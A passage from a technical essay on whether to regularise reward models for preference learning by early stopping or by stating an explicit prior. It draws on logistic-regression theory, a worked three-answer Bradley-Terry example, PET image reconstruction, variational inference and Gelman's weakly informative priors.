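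Bao also proves that the two directions roughly align much earlier, though for a dataset with a margin of 0.01 the proof guarantees a cosine of only about 0.1 between them. In Bao's simulations, however, the direction levelled off long before the length did. If that is typical, most of a long training run makes the model more confident.

*The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* concluded that it can be worth continuing to train long after the last training error has gone, because the weights are still approaching the maximum-margin direction. This makes sense if that direction is a good one, as it often is when the labels are clean. When some of the labels are wrong, the maximum-margin direction has to fit those labels too.

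### What stopping gains when the choices are noisy

Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*, analysed the noisy case. They assumed Gaussian features and labels that follow a logistic model with some true weights $w^*$. For a reward model, this means the feature differences are Gaussian and the Bradley-Terry model is correct. They focused mainly on problems where the labels contain a fixed amount of noise, so that even $w^*$ makes errors, and where the features have at least as many dimensions as there are examples, so that the training data are separable despite the noise.

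For every problem of this kind, gradient descent with a well-chosen stopping time approaches the lowest possible log loss as the dataset grows. It is also calibrated, meaning its predicted probabilities approach the true ones, and consistent, meaning its error rate approaches the lowest possible. If gradient descent instead runs to the limit, its log loss on new data is infinite, and its predicted probabilities stay wrong by at least a constant amount however large the dataset.

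Log loss on new data can grow without limit even when $w$ points in a good direction. Suppose people prefer answer A to answer B 73% of the time, and the model correctly puts A ahead. The expected log loss is 0.58 if the reward difference has its true value of 1. It rises to 1.35 at a difference of 5 and 2.69 at 10, because the model becomes more certain about a choice that goes the other way 27% of the time. Since the length of $w$ grows only logarithmically with training time, reaching 10 takes roughly the square of the time needed to reach 5. A team that trains somewhat too long will therefore see log loss on new data rise gradually.

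Overconfidence alone wouldn't matter to someone who uses the reward model only to pick the better of two answers. Wu and colleagues therefore also studied the error rate, which depends only on the direction of the weight vector. They constructed a broad class of problems in which a few directions carry the signal and the number of dimensions is somewhat larger than the number of examples $n$. In these problems, any classifier that fits every training label has an error rate above the best possible by at least a constant times $1/\sqrt{\ln n}$.

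This bound falls so slowly that halving it means quadrupling $\ln n$, which takes a dataset of 1,000 examples to $1{,}000^4$, or a trillion. Halving the excess error of stopped gradient descent takes roughly 16 times as much data, by Wu and colleagues' general bound. Any fit that reproduces every label needs exponentially many examples to reach a small excess error, while stopped descent needs polynomially many.

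People who label answers carelessly may not follow the logistic model, since a slip can be as likely on an easy pair as on a close one. Buna, Liu and Rebeschini (2026) studied this kind of noise in *Minimax Optimal Early-Stopped Gradient Descent for Gaussian Mixture Classification*. Their data come from two overlapping Gaussian clusters, and each label flips with a fixed probability. If the variances of the features fall off quickly and smoothly, early-stopped gradient descent on log loss attains the best rate any classifier can achieve. In a simulation with 972 examples, 3,888 features and 10% of labels flipped, the excess error fell and then rose as the model approached a perfect fit.

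Both papers use an oracle to choose the stopping time. Wu and colleagues stop when the training loss falls to the level that the true weights, or the strongest part of them, would reach on the same data. Buna and colleagues stop when $w$ is four times as long as the true weights. Applying either rule requires already knowing a good deal about the true weights, so the theorems show that a good stopping time exists but not how to find it.

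Fitting every noisy label does not always hurt accuracy. In an experiment from *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, neural networks learned to tell 2,800 cats from 2,800 dogs while also training on 1,400 pictures of cars with random labels. As the smaller and shallower networks memorised the cars, their accuracy on new cats and dogs eventually fell. The larger, deeper convolutional networks reached their highest accuracy only after they had memorised every car, and lost little of it afterwards. The pattern was the same when the random labels were on cats and dogs instead of cars.

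The accompanying theory covers kernel regression with squared error. It compares the part of a kernel that learns the shared rule with the part that memorises individual examples. At one critical balance between the two parts, the fully converged fit makes fewer classification errors than any early-stopped fit from any kernel in the family.

This is serious evidence against assuming that a large reward model must rank answers worse once it has memorised the mistaken comparisons in its training data. It is a limited guide to preference data, though, because the networks had 7,000 images to learn from, and because the result concerns error rates, and a network can become badly overconfident even while its accuracy holds steady.

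### How close a stopped fit is to one with a prior

In least squares, the estimation risk of a stopped fit is at most 1.69 times that of ridge at matched settings. No comparably tight risk bound is available for logistic regression, but Wu and colleagues bounded how much the two fits can differ in length and direction. They set the ridge penalty to $\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2$ with $\lambda = 1/t$, where $t$ is the step size times the number of steps. At every stopping time, the stopped $w$ is then between 0.585 and 3.415 times as long as the ridge solution, and the angle between them is at most 45 degrees.

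The theorem is loose because it covers any smooth convex loss. If feature differences are spread evenly over all directions, two reward models 45 degrees apart disagree on the order of a quarter of new pairs, so the guarantee rules out little besides severe disagreement.

On separable data the angle eventually shrinks to zero, because both paths approach the maximum-margin direction as $t$ grows and $\lambda$ falls. The distance between the two solutions also shrinks to zero if the comparisons with the smallest margins span all the directions in the data, which is common in high dimensions. Without this condition the distance can grow without limit, as it does for a dataset of two points given by Wu and colleagues.

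Paik, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Basic Inequalities for First-Order Optimization Algorithms with Applications to Statistical Risk Analysis*, compare the two methods by the quantity that ridge minimises. Let $\theta_0$ be the starting point and $\theta_T$ the parameters after $T$ steps of size $\eta$, and set $\lambda = 1/(\eta T)$. Then

$$\min_z\left(L(z)+\tfrac{\lambda}{4}\lVert z-\theta_0\rVert^2\right)\;\le\; L(\theta_T)+\tfrac{\lambda}{4}\lVert\theta_T-\theta_0\rVert^2\;\le\;\min_z\left(L(z)+\lambda\lVert z-\theta_0\rVert^2\right)$$

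By the standard of a ridge penalty, the stopped fit is thus nearly as good as the best fit under a penalty four times as strong. The penalty is on distance from the starting point, which for a reward model would be the pretrained weights. In Paik and colleagues' experiments, which included logistic regression with more parameters than examples, early stopping and the ridge penalty gave much more similar results than the inequality guarantees.

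### Three answers, one of them compared once

*Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) gives an example small enough to work through in full. Three answers to one prompt have true rewards of 1, 0 and 0, and each has its own parameter. People compare answers 1 and 2 a thousand times, but compare answers 1 and 3 only once. Under the Bradley-Terry model, answer 1 beats answer 2 about 731 times. Answer 3 wins its single comparison with probability $1-\sigma(1) = 0.27$.

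If answer 3 wins, nothing in the data counts against it, so its estimated reward rises towards infinity as the fit converges. A policy trained on these estimates would learn to prefer an answer whose true reward is zero. If answer 1 wins instead, the estimate for answer 3 falls towards minus infinity. The fit then correctly ranks answer 1 above answer 3, but its log loss on new comparisons between them still grows without bound, because answer 3 would win 27% of them.

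Zhu and colleagues turned this into a theorem in which the pairs are drawn at random and answers 1 and 3 are compared once on average. For any dataset of more than 500 comparisons, there is a problem of this kind in which the converged fit has arbitrarily large log loss with probability at least 9%. This is the 36% chance that the two answers are compared exactly once, multiplied by the chance of at least 26% that the worse one is then preferred. The risk increases with more answers. If ten answers with a true reward of 0 were each compared with answer 1 once, there would be a 96% chance that at least one of them was preferred to it.

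With a thousand comparisons between answers 1 and 2 and only one between answers 1 and 3, the first difference is also estimated much more precisely. *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs* (Han, Luo and Xu, 2026) bounds the error for a pair partly by its effective resistance, which treats each comparison as an electrical resistor connecting two items. The resistance between answers 1 and 2 is a thousandth of that between answers 1 and 3. Typical errors scale with the square root of the resistance, so the difference between answers 1 and 3 is about 32 times as uncertain as the difference between answers 1 and 2.

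Gradient flow shows how stopping deals with this. Let $u = r_1 - r_2$ and $v = r_3 - r_1$, start all rewards at zero, and follow the gradient of the mean log loss over the 1,001 comparisons:

$$\frac{du}{dt} = \frac{2\,(731 - 1000\,\sigma(u)) - \sigma(-v)}{1001}, \qquad \frac{dv}{dt} = \frac{2\,\sigma(-v) - (731 - 1000\,\sigma(u))}{1001}$$

The thousand comparisons dominate at first. By $t = 10$ the difference between answers 1 and 2 is 0.98, almost its true value of 1. Answer 1 has risen by half of that difference and answer 2 has fallen by the other half, while answer 3 has barely moved. From then on $u$ is nearly constant, and adding half the first equation to the second leaves

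$$\frac{dv}{dt} \approx \frac{1.5}{1001}\,\sigma(-v), \qquad\text{so}\qquad t \approx 667\,\left(v + e^{v} - 0.108\right)$$

Answer 3 draws level with answer 1 when $v = 0$, at about $t = 596$.

| Time $t$ | Reward of answer 1 | Reward of answer 2 | Reward of answer 3 | Predicted chance that 3 beats 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.49 | −0.49 | 0.01 | 38% |
| 100 | 0.47 | −0.53 | 0.06 | 40% |
| 596 | 0.33 | −0.67 | 0.33 | 50% |
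| 14,600 | −0.65 | −1.65 | 2.30 | 95% |
| 69,000 | −1.20 | −2.20 | 3.40 | 99% |

The stopping time doesn't need to be precise in this example, because any $t$ between about 10 and 596 gives a good estimate for the first pair and puts answer 1 on top. If training processes one comparison at a time with a step size of 0.01, each epoch adds about 10 to $t$, and answer 3 takes about 60 epochs to catch up with answer 1.

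Early stopping works here as it does in least squares. At the starting point, the loss has about 1,300 times more curvature along the direction that separates answers 1 and 2 than along the one that separates answer 3 from the other two. Fitting therefore finishes along the first direction before it has made much progress along the second.

### What a single gradient step does

Zhu and colleagues also have an exact result for the earliest possible stop. If all rewards start equal, then after one step of gradient descent

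$$\hat r(a) - \hat r(a') = \alpha\,\Big[\big(n_+(a) - n_-(a)\big) - \big(n_+(a') - n_-(a')\big)\Big]$$

where $n_+$ and $n_-$ count an answer's wins and losses. The step size $\alpha$ absorbs each comparison's initial weight of one half. One step therefore ranks answers by wins minus losses. In the example the totals are 461 for answer 1, −462 for answer 2 and 1 for answer 3.

Zhu and colleagues give this as a reason why training for an epoch or two works well, since an answer with few comparisons cannot build up a large total. They describe it as a penalty on rarely seen answers, but a total near zero is a penalty only relative to answers that win a lot. Answers 2 and 3 have equal true rewards, yet answer 3 scores well above answer 2, and at $t = 10$ the model still gives answer 3 a 62% chance of beating answer 2.

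Ranking answers by their totals, wins minus losses, also favours answers that were compared more often. An answer that wins 550 of 1,000 comparisons has a total of 100, while one that wins 45 of 50 against similar opponents has a total of 40. More steps correct this, so stopping too early also makes the ranking worse.

Zhu and colleagues' own remedy is to continue training but soften the labels. After each epoch, iterative data smoothing moves every label a fraction $\beta$ of the way towards the model's current predicted probability. For a rarely compared pair, the label moves towards one half before the reward has changed much. The result still depends on when training ends, because in the differential equations they use to analyse the method, a pair on which labellers disagree has only one equilibrium, where both answers have the same reward and the preference is lost.

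A pair with $m$ unanimous choices behaves differently under the same equations. Its reward difference $d$ settles where $m(1-\sigma(d)) = (\beta/\alpha)\,d$. This is exactly the posterior mode under a Gaussian prior on $d$ with precision (inverse variance) $\beta/\alpha$, so the smoothing has the same effect on the final $d$ as that prior.

### The same example with an explicit prior

If each of the three rewards has a Gaussian prior with mean zero and precision $\tau$, running the fit to convergence gives finite estimates, but a weak prior still lets answer 3 come first. When answers 1 and 3 tie, the single comparison contributes $1/2$ to the gradient for $r_3$ and the prior contributes $-\tau r_3$. These cancel at convergence, so $r_3 = r_1 = 1/(2\tau)$. The three rewards sum to zero, so $r_2 = -1/\tau$ and the difference between answers 1 and 2 is $1.5/\tau$. The thousand comparisons keep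 that difference at about 0.995, so the tie occurs at $\tau \approx 1.51$.

Answer 1 therefore ranks first only if the prior's standard deviation is below about 0.81. A standard deviation of 1, which may look just as sensible, gives answer 3 a 55% chance of beating answer 1. *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons* (2022) recommends a prior equivalent to giving each player two fictitious games, one won and one lost. That prior guarantees a finite fit, but here it gives answer 3 a 65% chance of beating answer 1. A prior that matched the real spread of the three rewards would have a standard deviation of about 0.47 and would rank answer 1 first.

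The rule $\lambda = 1/t$ matches early stopping to ridge fairly well. A precision of 1.51 on the summed loss is a penalty of $1.51/1001$ on the mean loss, which corresponds to $t \approx 664$, while the actual crossing is at $t = 596$. The match is worse earlier in training. At $t = 10$ the stopped fit has a difference of 0.98 between answers 1 and 2, but ridge with $\lambda = 0.1$ shrinks it to 0.80. As in least squares, stopping leaves well-covered comparisons almost unchanged, while a ridge penalty of matching strength shrinks them noticeably.

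### When the rare comparison is right

In this example, stopping early keeps a single choice between two answers from turning into near-certainty, whether or not the choice was mistaken. If the true rewards were 1, 0 and 3, answer 3 would win its only comparison 88% of the time. That win would produce the same dataset and the same stopped fit, so the model would rank the best answer below answer 1.

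Early stopping can also override stronger evidence. If the true rewards were 1 for answer 1 and 0 for answer 3, answer 3 would win ten comparisons out of ten by luck only about once in 500,000 tries. Yet after ten such wins, a fit stopped at $t = 10$ would still put answer 1 first, and answer 3 would catch up only at about $t = 60$. The converged fit with a prior standard deviation of 0.47 gets both cases right, ranking answer 1 first when it has lost one comparison to answer 3 and answer 3 first when it has won all ten. Stopping at $t = 200$ would do the same, but the thousand comparisons between answers 1 and 2 give no reason to choose 200, since the fit to them has settled by $t = 10$.

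These results also depend on the starting values. A pretrained model rarely begins with equal rewards, and might start answer 3 one point above the other two because that answer is longer or more fluent. Suppose the single comparison then correctly favours answer 1. The thousand other comparisons bring answer 1 to within half a point of answer 3 by about $t = 10$, but closing the remaining gap takes until about $t = 596$, exactly as long as the mistaken comparison took to do harm. If training stops before then, the reward for an answer that people have rarely compared mostly reflects what the pretrained model already favoured.

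## The case for stating the prior and running the fit to convergence

Some statisticians accept that early stopping works much like a prior but still prefer to state the prior explicitly. In his post *Early stopping and penalized likelihood*, Gelman explained that he can understand an algorithm better if he can interpret it as optimising an objective function, and that different stopping rules lead to different solutions. In a reply under the post, he called early stopping "an algorithmic way to effectively alter the optimization criterion" and said he preferred penalised optimisation or full Bayesian inference.

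The post drew on Gelman's first statistics paper, *Constrained Maximum Entropy Methods in an Image Reconstruction Problem* (1989). The paper tracked the likelihood and entropy of successive reconstructions of a simplified medical image. Entropy here measures how evenly brightness is spread. Maximum likelihood fitted the data more closely, but maximum entropy produced more reasonable images.

An anonymous commenter on the post argued that if a loss has a single best solution and that solution is unsatisfactory, the loss is wrong and should be changed. The commenter objected less to early stopping where the algorithm can get stuck in a poor local optimum anyway. A reward model that trains only its last layer has no such local optima, so the objection applies to it fully. It applies less strongly to training the whole network.

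### Why stopping cannot improve on a correct prior

If the true coefficients come from the prior and the noise has the distribution the model assumes, the posterior mean has the lowest average squared error of any estimate based on the same data. With a Gaussian prior and Gaussian noise, the posterior mean is also the posterior mode. This is why early stopping could not beat the best ridge penalty in the comparison by Ali and colleagues. No other stopping rule could beat it either, including one that sets examples aside to decide when to stop.

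The cost of missing the optimum has a simple form. In one direction, let $\tau^2$ be the prior variance of the coefficient, $v = \sigma^2/(ns)$ the variance of its least-squares estimate, and $f$ the fraction of that estimate that the fit keeps. The average squared error is

$$(1-f)^2\tau^2 + f^2 v \;=\; \frac{\tau^2 v}{\tau^2+v} + (\tau^2+v)\,(f-f^*)^2, \qquad f^* = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+v}$$

With 100 examples, $\sigma^2=1$, $s=0.1$ and $\tau^2=0.1$, the best fraction is 0.5 and the error is 0.05. The matching ridge penalty is $\lambda^*=\sigma^2/(n\tau^2)=0.1$.

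This holds only on average. Any extra shrinkage helps if a coefficient is zero, but nobody can know in advance whether it is.

The argument is also slightly weaker for reward models. Under log loss, the best prediction averages over the whole posterior, and the posterior mode only approximates that average. In the earlier example of three people who all prefer answer A, the mode gives a 71% chance that the next person will prefer A, and the average gives 69%. Stopping the fit at a reward difference of 0.81, just before it converges to 0.88, would therefore give a better prediction, but would improve expected log loss by only about 0.0005.

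### Shrinking twice

Stopping a fit that already has a prior shrinks the coefficients twice. Adding the ridge penalty to gradient flow gives, in one direction,

$$\frac{db}{dt} = s(\hat b - b) - \lambda b, \qquad b(0)=0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad b(t) = \frac{s}{s+\lambda}\left(1-e^{-t(s+\lambda)}\right)\hat b$$

The first factor is the shrinkage from the prior and the second is the shrinkage from stopping. The second is below 1 at any finite $t$, so the stopped fit is always shrunk more than the converged one. With $s=\lambda=0.1$ and $t=10$, the stopped fit is 0.43 times the least-squares estimate and the converged fit is 0.50 times.

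Whether the extra shrinkage helps depends on the prior. The table continues the example in which the correct penalty is 0.1.

| Penalty used | Error at $t=1$ | Error at $t=10$ | Error at convergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 (prior too weak) | 0.083 | 0.052 | 0.083 |
| 0.1 (prior correct) | 0.084 | 0.051 | 0.050 |
| 1 (prior too strong) | 0.089 | 0.083 | 0.083 |

The pattern holds in every direction at once if all coefficients have the same prior variance. When $\lambda$ is at least $\lambda^*$, the converged fit keeps no more than the best fraction in any direction. The fraction only rises during training, so every step reduces the average error. This agrees with Stark and Steinberger's result for the error on new data.

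When $\lambda$ is below $\lambda^*$, the fit passes the best fraction in each direction at time

$$t(s) = \frac{1}{s+\lambda}\,\ln\frac{s+\lambda^*}{\lambda^*-\lambda}$$

Stopping at the latest of these times beats running to convergence, because each coefficient is then either at its best value or closer to it than at convergence. For $\lambda=0.01$, the times are about 2.5 for $s=1$, 7.3 for $s=0.1$ and 10 for $s=0.01$. No single stopping time is best for all three, but raising the penalty to 0.1 corrects every direction at once. As $\lambda$ approaches $\lambda^*$, the times grow without limit.

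The harm from stopping a correct fit early can be small. Stopping at $t=10$ adds about 2% to the error in the table, and even a fit with no stated prior loses at most 22% in Bayes risk if it stops at the best time. The optimality argument is therefore more a reason to expect no gain from stopping a well-specified Bayesian fit than a reason to expect large losses.

### How the implied prior changes with the algorithm

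A stated prior stays the same when an engineer changes the training code, but the prior implied by early stopping depends on the starting point and the optimiser, as in the earlier examples of momentum and conjugate gradients. *Optimal Explicit and Implicit Regularization Strengths in High-Dimensional Continual Linear Regression* (2026) studies models that train on a series of tasks, starting each task from the weights left by the previous one. After $k$ steps of size $\gamma$, the new weight in a direction still includes the old weight multiplied by $(1-\gamma s)^k$.

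Suppose a team collects 300 new examples each week and trains on them until $t=10$, starting from last week's stopped weights. In a direction with $s=1$, last week's value has a weight of only 0.005% in the new one, so after ten weeks the model in effect uses only the latest 300 examples in that direction. Bayesian updating would use each week's posterior as the next week's prior, so all 3,000 examples would count.

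Step size matters less. After $k$ steps of size $\epsilon$, gradient descent has reached a fraction $1-(1-\epsilon s)^k$ of the least-squares estimate. At $t=k\epsilon=1$ and $s=1$, infinitely small steps reach 63% of the estimate and two steps of 0.5 reach 75%. At $s=0.1$, they reach 9.5% and 9.8%.

Newton's method divides the gradient by the curvature of the loss. In least squares, the first step from $b_0$ is

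$$b_0 + \frac{1}{s}\,s(\hat b - b_0) = \hat b$$

so it reaches the final answer at once from any starting point and leaves no path to stop on. Taking smaller Newton steps restores a path, but it shrinks every direction by the same fraction. That removes the main benefit of early stopping, which is to shrink the poorly measured directions most.

*When Does Preconditioning Help or Hurt Generalization?* (2020) compares gradient descent with natural gradient descent, which rescales the gradient by curvature. When each method was stopped at its best time, gradient descent had the lower bias if the signal was spread evenly over all directions, while natural gradient descent had the lower bias if the signal lay mostly in the directions where the features vary least. Choosing between them therefore amounts to an assumption about how the signal is distributed across those directions.

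Reparameterising the model can change the implied prior even more. In *Implicit Regularization via Hadamard Product Over-Parametrization in High-Dimensional Linear Regression*, Zhao, Yang and He (2019) replaced each coefficient with a product of two factors and ran gradient descent on the same squared error. When they started from small values and stopped early, nearly all the estimated coefficients were close to zero.

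A single positive coefficient shows why. If both factors start at 0.01 and $s=1$, the coefficient obeys $db/dt = 2b(\hat b - b)$, so its growth rate depends on its estimate $\hat b$. By $t=10$, a coefficient with $\hat b=1$ has reached its full value, while one with $\hat b=0.1$ has reached only 0.7% of its own. Ordinary gradient flow would have brought both to more than 99.99% of their full values.

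On separable comparisons, the optimiser also affects the direction in which the weights grow. Gradient descent approaches the direction that maximises the margin relative to the Euclidean length of $w$. *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) proves that Adam, the most common optimiser in deep learning, favours a margin relative to the largest entry of $w$. Spreading weight over many features does not increase that measure as long as no entry exceeds the current largest.

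Even the batch size can affect which solution Adam approaches. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025) constructs datasets on which Adam approaches the maximum-Euclidean-margin solution when it processes one example at a time, but not when it processes all of them together. Both results describe the limit of long training, so they don't show how far apart two fits stopped early would be.

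Adding a ridge penalty to the log loss removes this ambiguity when only the last layer trains. Wu and colleagues note that the penalised solution is unique even if the log loss alone has no finite minimum. Any optimiser that converges must therefore produce the same reward model. With Adam, the penalty no longer shrinks each weight by a constant factor, according to the textbook *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025). Adam therefore takes a different path to the same solution.

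A defender of early stopping could try to recover the implied prior after training. *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2026) presents a method for inferring which penalty a model behaves as if it had been trained with, and tests it on early-stopped least squares, where the correct penalty is known from theory. This would answer part of Gelman's objection, but the team would learn which prior it had assumed only after training.

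### Medical imaging and the EM algorithm

Positron emission tomography (PET) is the classic case of stopping an EM algorithm on purpose. A patient receives a radioactive tracer, detectors count the radiation, and EM searches for the tracer image that makes the counts most likely. Later iterations increasingly fit noise in the counts, so the image becomes speckled. *The effect of Q.Clear reconstruction on quantification and spatial resolution* reports that clinics usually stop OSEM, a faster version of EM, after two to four iterations. Stopping early reduces the noise in the image but biases the measured activity in lesions.

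Nunez and Llacer compared early stopping with using a stated prior in *A Fast Bayesian Reconstruction Algorithm for Emission Tomography with Entropy Prior* (1990). Maximum likelihood gave good images if it was stopped when the image was statistically consistent with the counts. Their Bayesian algorithm, which used an entropy prior, converged to images with similar sharpness and noise that didn't deteriorate with more iterations. The Bayesian images were also more accurate in narrow structures, but running maximum likelihood past the stopping point and then lightly blurring the result gave the same improvement without a prior.

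Commercial scanners have since adopted stated penalties. Miwa, Yamao and colleagues (2025), in *Innovations in clinical PET image reconstruction*, describe Q.Clear, a system that penalises differences between neighbouring points in the image and runs the fit to convergence. They explain that how fast OSEM converges depends on the target's shape and the tracer's distribution. The same number of iterations can therefore leave different parts of an image at different stages of convergence.

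A stated penalty still needs tuning. Miwa and colleagues collected the best values for Q.Clear's penalty strength, which range from 100 to 4,000 depending on the tracer and the purpose of the scan. They also warn that the penalty can make small, faint lesions blend into the background.

Naeimi, Harsini and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative evaluation of Ordered Subset Expectation Maximization and Bayesian Penalized Likelihood algorithms*, reconstructed scans of 33 patients with both algorithms. Among patients who received a tracer for prostate cancer, the converged penalised fit gave peak lesion readings that were 2.98 higher on average than those from OSEM, whose median was 6.25. Liver readings varied less with the penalised fit, which suggests lower noise, but lesion detection did not markedly improve. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of convergence, because the OSEM images also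 went through a smoothing filter. The true activity in the lesions was also unknown.

### Variational inference that stops too soon

Variational inference learns a spread as well as a central value for each parameter, and the two can converge at very different speeds. *Variational Laplace for Bayesian neural networks* (Unlu and Aitchison, 2021) reports this in image classifiers trained with Adam. At the learning rate used, no parameter could move by more than about 4 in 100 epochs. The logarithm of each standard deviation started 3 below its value under the prior, so some spreads needed most of that range to return to the prior.

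Standard variational inference had not converged after 100 epochs. Learning the spreads of the fitted distribution faster brought that distribution closer to the posterior, but made predictions on test images worse. Unlu and Aitchison explain that stopping early leaves the spreads tiny, so the method is almost the same as searching for the posterior mode.

This is a problem for the argument that a Bayesian fit should always run to convergence. The cause could be a poor prior or the crude approximation, which treats every weight as independent. There is some evidence for the second explanation. Unlu and Aitchison's own method uses the same family of distributions but estimates the objective without random sampling, and its test performance changed much less when they sped up the fitting of the spreads. It also had the lowest log loss on all four image datasets, although they had tuned the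 weight on the prior for every method.

People also stop variational inference early by accident. Dhaka, Catalina and colleagues (2020), in *Robust, Accurate Stochastic Optimization for Variational Inference*, examined a common rule that ends the fit when its objective has almost stopped changing. They tested it on linear regressions whose exact posterior belonged to the family of distributions being fitted, so all remaining error came from the optimiser. The rule stopped the fit too soon. With a stricter threshold it never stopped, because the estimates of the objective were too noisy. Running every fit to convergence therefore requires a reliable test of convergence. Dhaka and colleagues proposed averaging over many late steps and borrowing convergence checks from sampling.

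### Samplers that stop too soon

A Langevin sampler follows the gradient of the log posterior while adding random noise, so that its position eventually becomes a draw from the posterior. For a Gaussian posterior with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, *Nested R̂* (2021), which Gelman co-wrote, uses the continuous-time version

$$dX_T = -(X_T-\mu)\,dT + \sqrt{2}\,\sigma\,dW_T$$

where $W_T$ is Brownian motion, the source of the noise. If every run starts at the same point $x_0$, the draws at time $T$ have

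$$\text{mean} = \mu + (x_0-\mu)e^{-T}, \qquad \text{variance} = \sigma^2\left(1-e^{-2T}\right)$$

The mean is too close to the starting point and the variance is too small.

| Time $T$ | Progress of the mean from $x_0$ to $\mu$ | Standard deviation, as a share of the correct value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% | 43% |
| 0.5 | 39% | 80% |
| 1 | 63% | 93% |
| 3 | 95% | 99.9% |

The sampler's mean moves just as it would in a stopped search for the posterior mode, so its lag can help only if the prior is too weak. The spread converges faster than the mean. At $T=1$, a sampler that started three standard deviations from the posterior mean gives nearly the correct uncertainty, but its mean is still 1.1 standard deviations off.

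This version of the sampler moves at the same relative speed in every direction. Without that rescaling, the sampler needs time proportional to the posterior variance in each direction. A short run would then understate the uncertainty most where it is largest, which for a reward model would be in properties that the comparisons hardly test.

The important choice is how long to run the sampler before collecting draws, a period called the warm-up. In one experiment in *Nested R̂*, 512 parallel runs reached the target accuracy with one draw each after a warm-up of 200 iterations. Four runs needed 200 to 400 draws each after the same warm-up. Collecting few draws per run reduces precision, which adding runs can restore, but adding runs can't correct for a warm-up that was too short.

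The standard convergence check tests whether runs from different starting points agree. If every run of a reward model starts from the same pretrained weights, the runs can agree long before any of them reaches the posterior. *Nested R̂* proves for the Gaussian case that the check is reliable only if the starting points are spread widely enough relative to the initial error.

### Weakly informative priors for separable data

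Logistic regression gives the most practical argument for stating a prior, because without one the fit does not converge on separable data. In *A weakly informative default prior distribution for logistic and other regression models*, Gelman, Jakulin and colleagues (2008) found separation in a 1964 survey of US voters, in which no Black respondent supported the Republican candidate. The maximum-likelihood coefficient was minus infinity, but the standard routine in R returned a finite number that depended only on when the routine stopped iterating.

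That routine uses a form of Newton's method. When all the comparisons of two answers agree, each Newton step increases the reward difference $d$ by $1/\sigma(d)$, which soon approaches 1. After 20 steps the difference is about 21. Gradient flow on the mean log loss would take more than a billion units of time to get that far, so the number of steps means little unless one also knows the algorithm.

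Gelman and colleagues base their remedy on the observation that few inputs change a log-odds by more than 5, which is enough to move a probability from 1% to 50%. They put all inputs on a common scale, then give each coefficient a Cauchy prior with centre 0 and scale 2.5. This distribution is bell-shaped, with much heavier tails than a normal one. Most of its probability lies at moderate values, but it allows an occasional large coefficient if the data support it. The posterior mode is finite even when the data are separable. In a medical dataset with separation, this prior changed one coefficient from −21 (standard error 889) to −6.7 (standard error 1.2).

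They also tested different priors by cross-validation on 45 public datasets. A Cauchy prior with scale 0.75 predicted best on average, and the standard routine in R did very badly. They note that its scores would have been even worse if it had not stopped after a finite number of iterations. Early stopping helped, but far less than a stated prior. The comparison doesn't show how well early stopping can work, because nobody had chosen the stopping point to improve predictions.

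Although a scale of 0.75 predicted best, Gelman and colleagues recommend 2.5 as the default because they think a general-purpose prior should contain less information than is really available. The choice matters a lot when there are few comparisons. If three people all prefer answer A, a Cauchy prior on the reward difference gives an 87% probability that the next person will agree at a scale of 2.5, and 61% at 0.75. If the least-squares results carry over, a deliberately weak prior is also where stopping early can still improve predictions.

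### When the prior is hard to state

A single weight in a neural network usually has no meaning that an analyst can reason about, unlike a coefficient in a voting model. Gelman, Simpson and Betancourt (2017), in *The prior can generally only be understood in the context of the likelihood*, recommend judging a prior by the data it predicts. This works well for the last layer of a reward model. Suppose the hidden state has 4,096 numbers, and two answers typically differ by about 1 in each. If every weight has a normal prior with standard deviation 1, reward differences have a standard deviation of 64. A model with weights drawn from this prior would give one answer a more than 95% chance of being preferred in 96% of pairs. A prior standard deviation of 1/64 reduces the typical reward difference to about 1.

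Simulation makes the same check possible for a whole network, but it is harder to know what to change when the predictions look wrong. Gelman, Simpson and Betancourt admit that they know of no general technique for finding the problem areas in complex hierarchical models.

They also say clearly that leaving out the prior is not neutral. In their example, a survey of about 3,000 people suggested that the most attractive parents were 8 percentage points more likely to have daughters, with a standard error of 3.3. A flat prior implies a 99.2% chance that the difference is positive. But sex ratios hardly vary between populations, and a prior that allows for differences of about half a percentage point reduces the estimate to 0.2 points.

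Another objection concerns the information in pretrained weights. In a direction where the training data have no variance, the coefficient stays at its starting value $b_0$ without a penalty, but an ordinary ridge penalty makes it follow

$$b(t) = e^{-\lambda t}\,b_0$$

and end at zero. Running to convergence with ordinary weight decay would therefore erase what the model knew about everything the comparisons don't cover. Centring the penalty on the pretrained weights solves this, at the cost of keeping a copy of them. It still leaves the team to decide how far each weight should be free to move, and a single width for all of them may be as arbitrary as a stopping time.

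Early stopping also takes less compute, because one training run passes through every possible stopping time, while each candidate penalty needs its own run to convergence. The difference is trivial for a last layer with 4,096 weights and 300 comparisons, where each fit takes seconds, but substantial when the whole network is trained. The case for convergence is also weaker when training the whole network, because the penalised loss may have many local optima, so the result can again depend on the starting point and the optimiser.

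## The case for keeping a distribution over reward functions

Stopping early and stating a prior both leave a team with a single reward function. Suppose this function gives a score of 1.5 both to an answer much like those in most of the team's 300 comparisons and to an answer in a style that no labeller has judged. The first score rests on evidence and the second is close to a guess, but the team can't tell this from the scores alone. Some researchers argue that, with so few comparisons, knowing where the rewards are uncertain is more useful than a slightly better estimate. With that knowledge, the team could collect comparisons where it knows least and steer the policy away from answers whose high scores have little support.

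If a reward model gives answer A a 50% chance of beating answer B, people may be evenly divided, or the model may have no evidence either way. The predicted probability is the same in both cases. *RewardUQ* (2026), which compares methods for measuring uncertainty in reward models, uses the standard terms for these two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness in people's choices, which remains no matter how many comparisons are collected. Epistemic uncertainty comes from limited data. In the earlier example of three people who all prefer answer A, the 12% chance that B is actually better is epistemic.

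### Stopped fits as draws from a distribution

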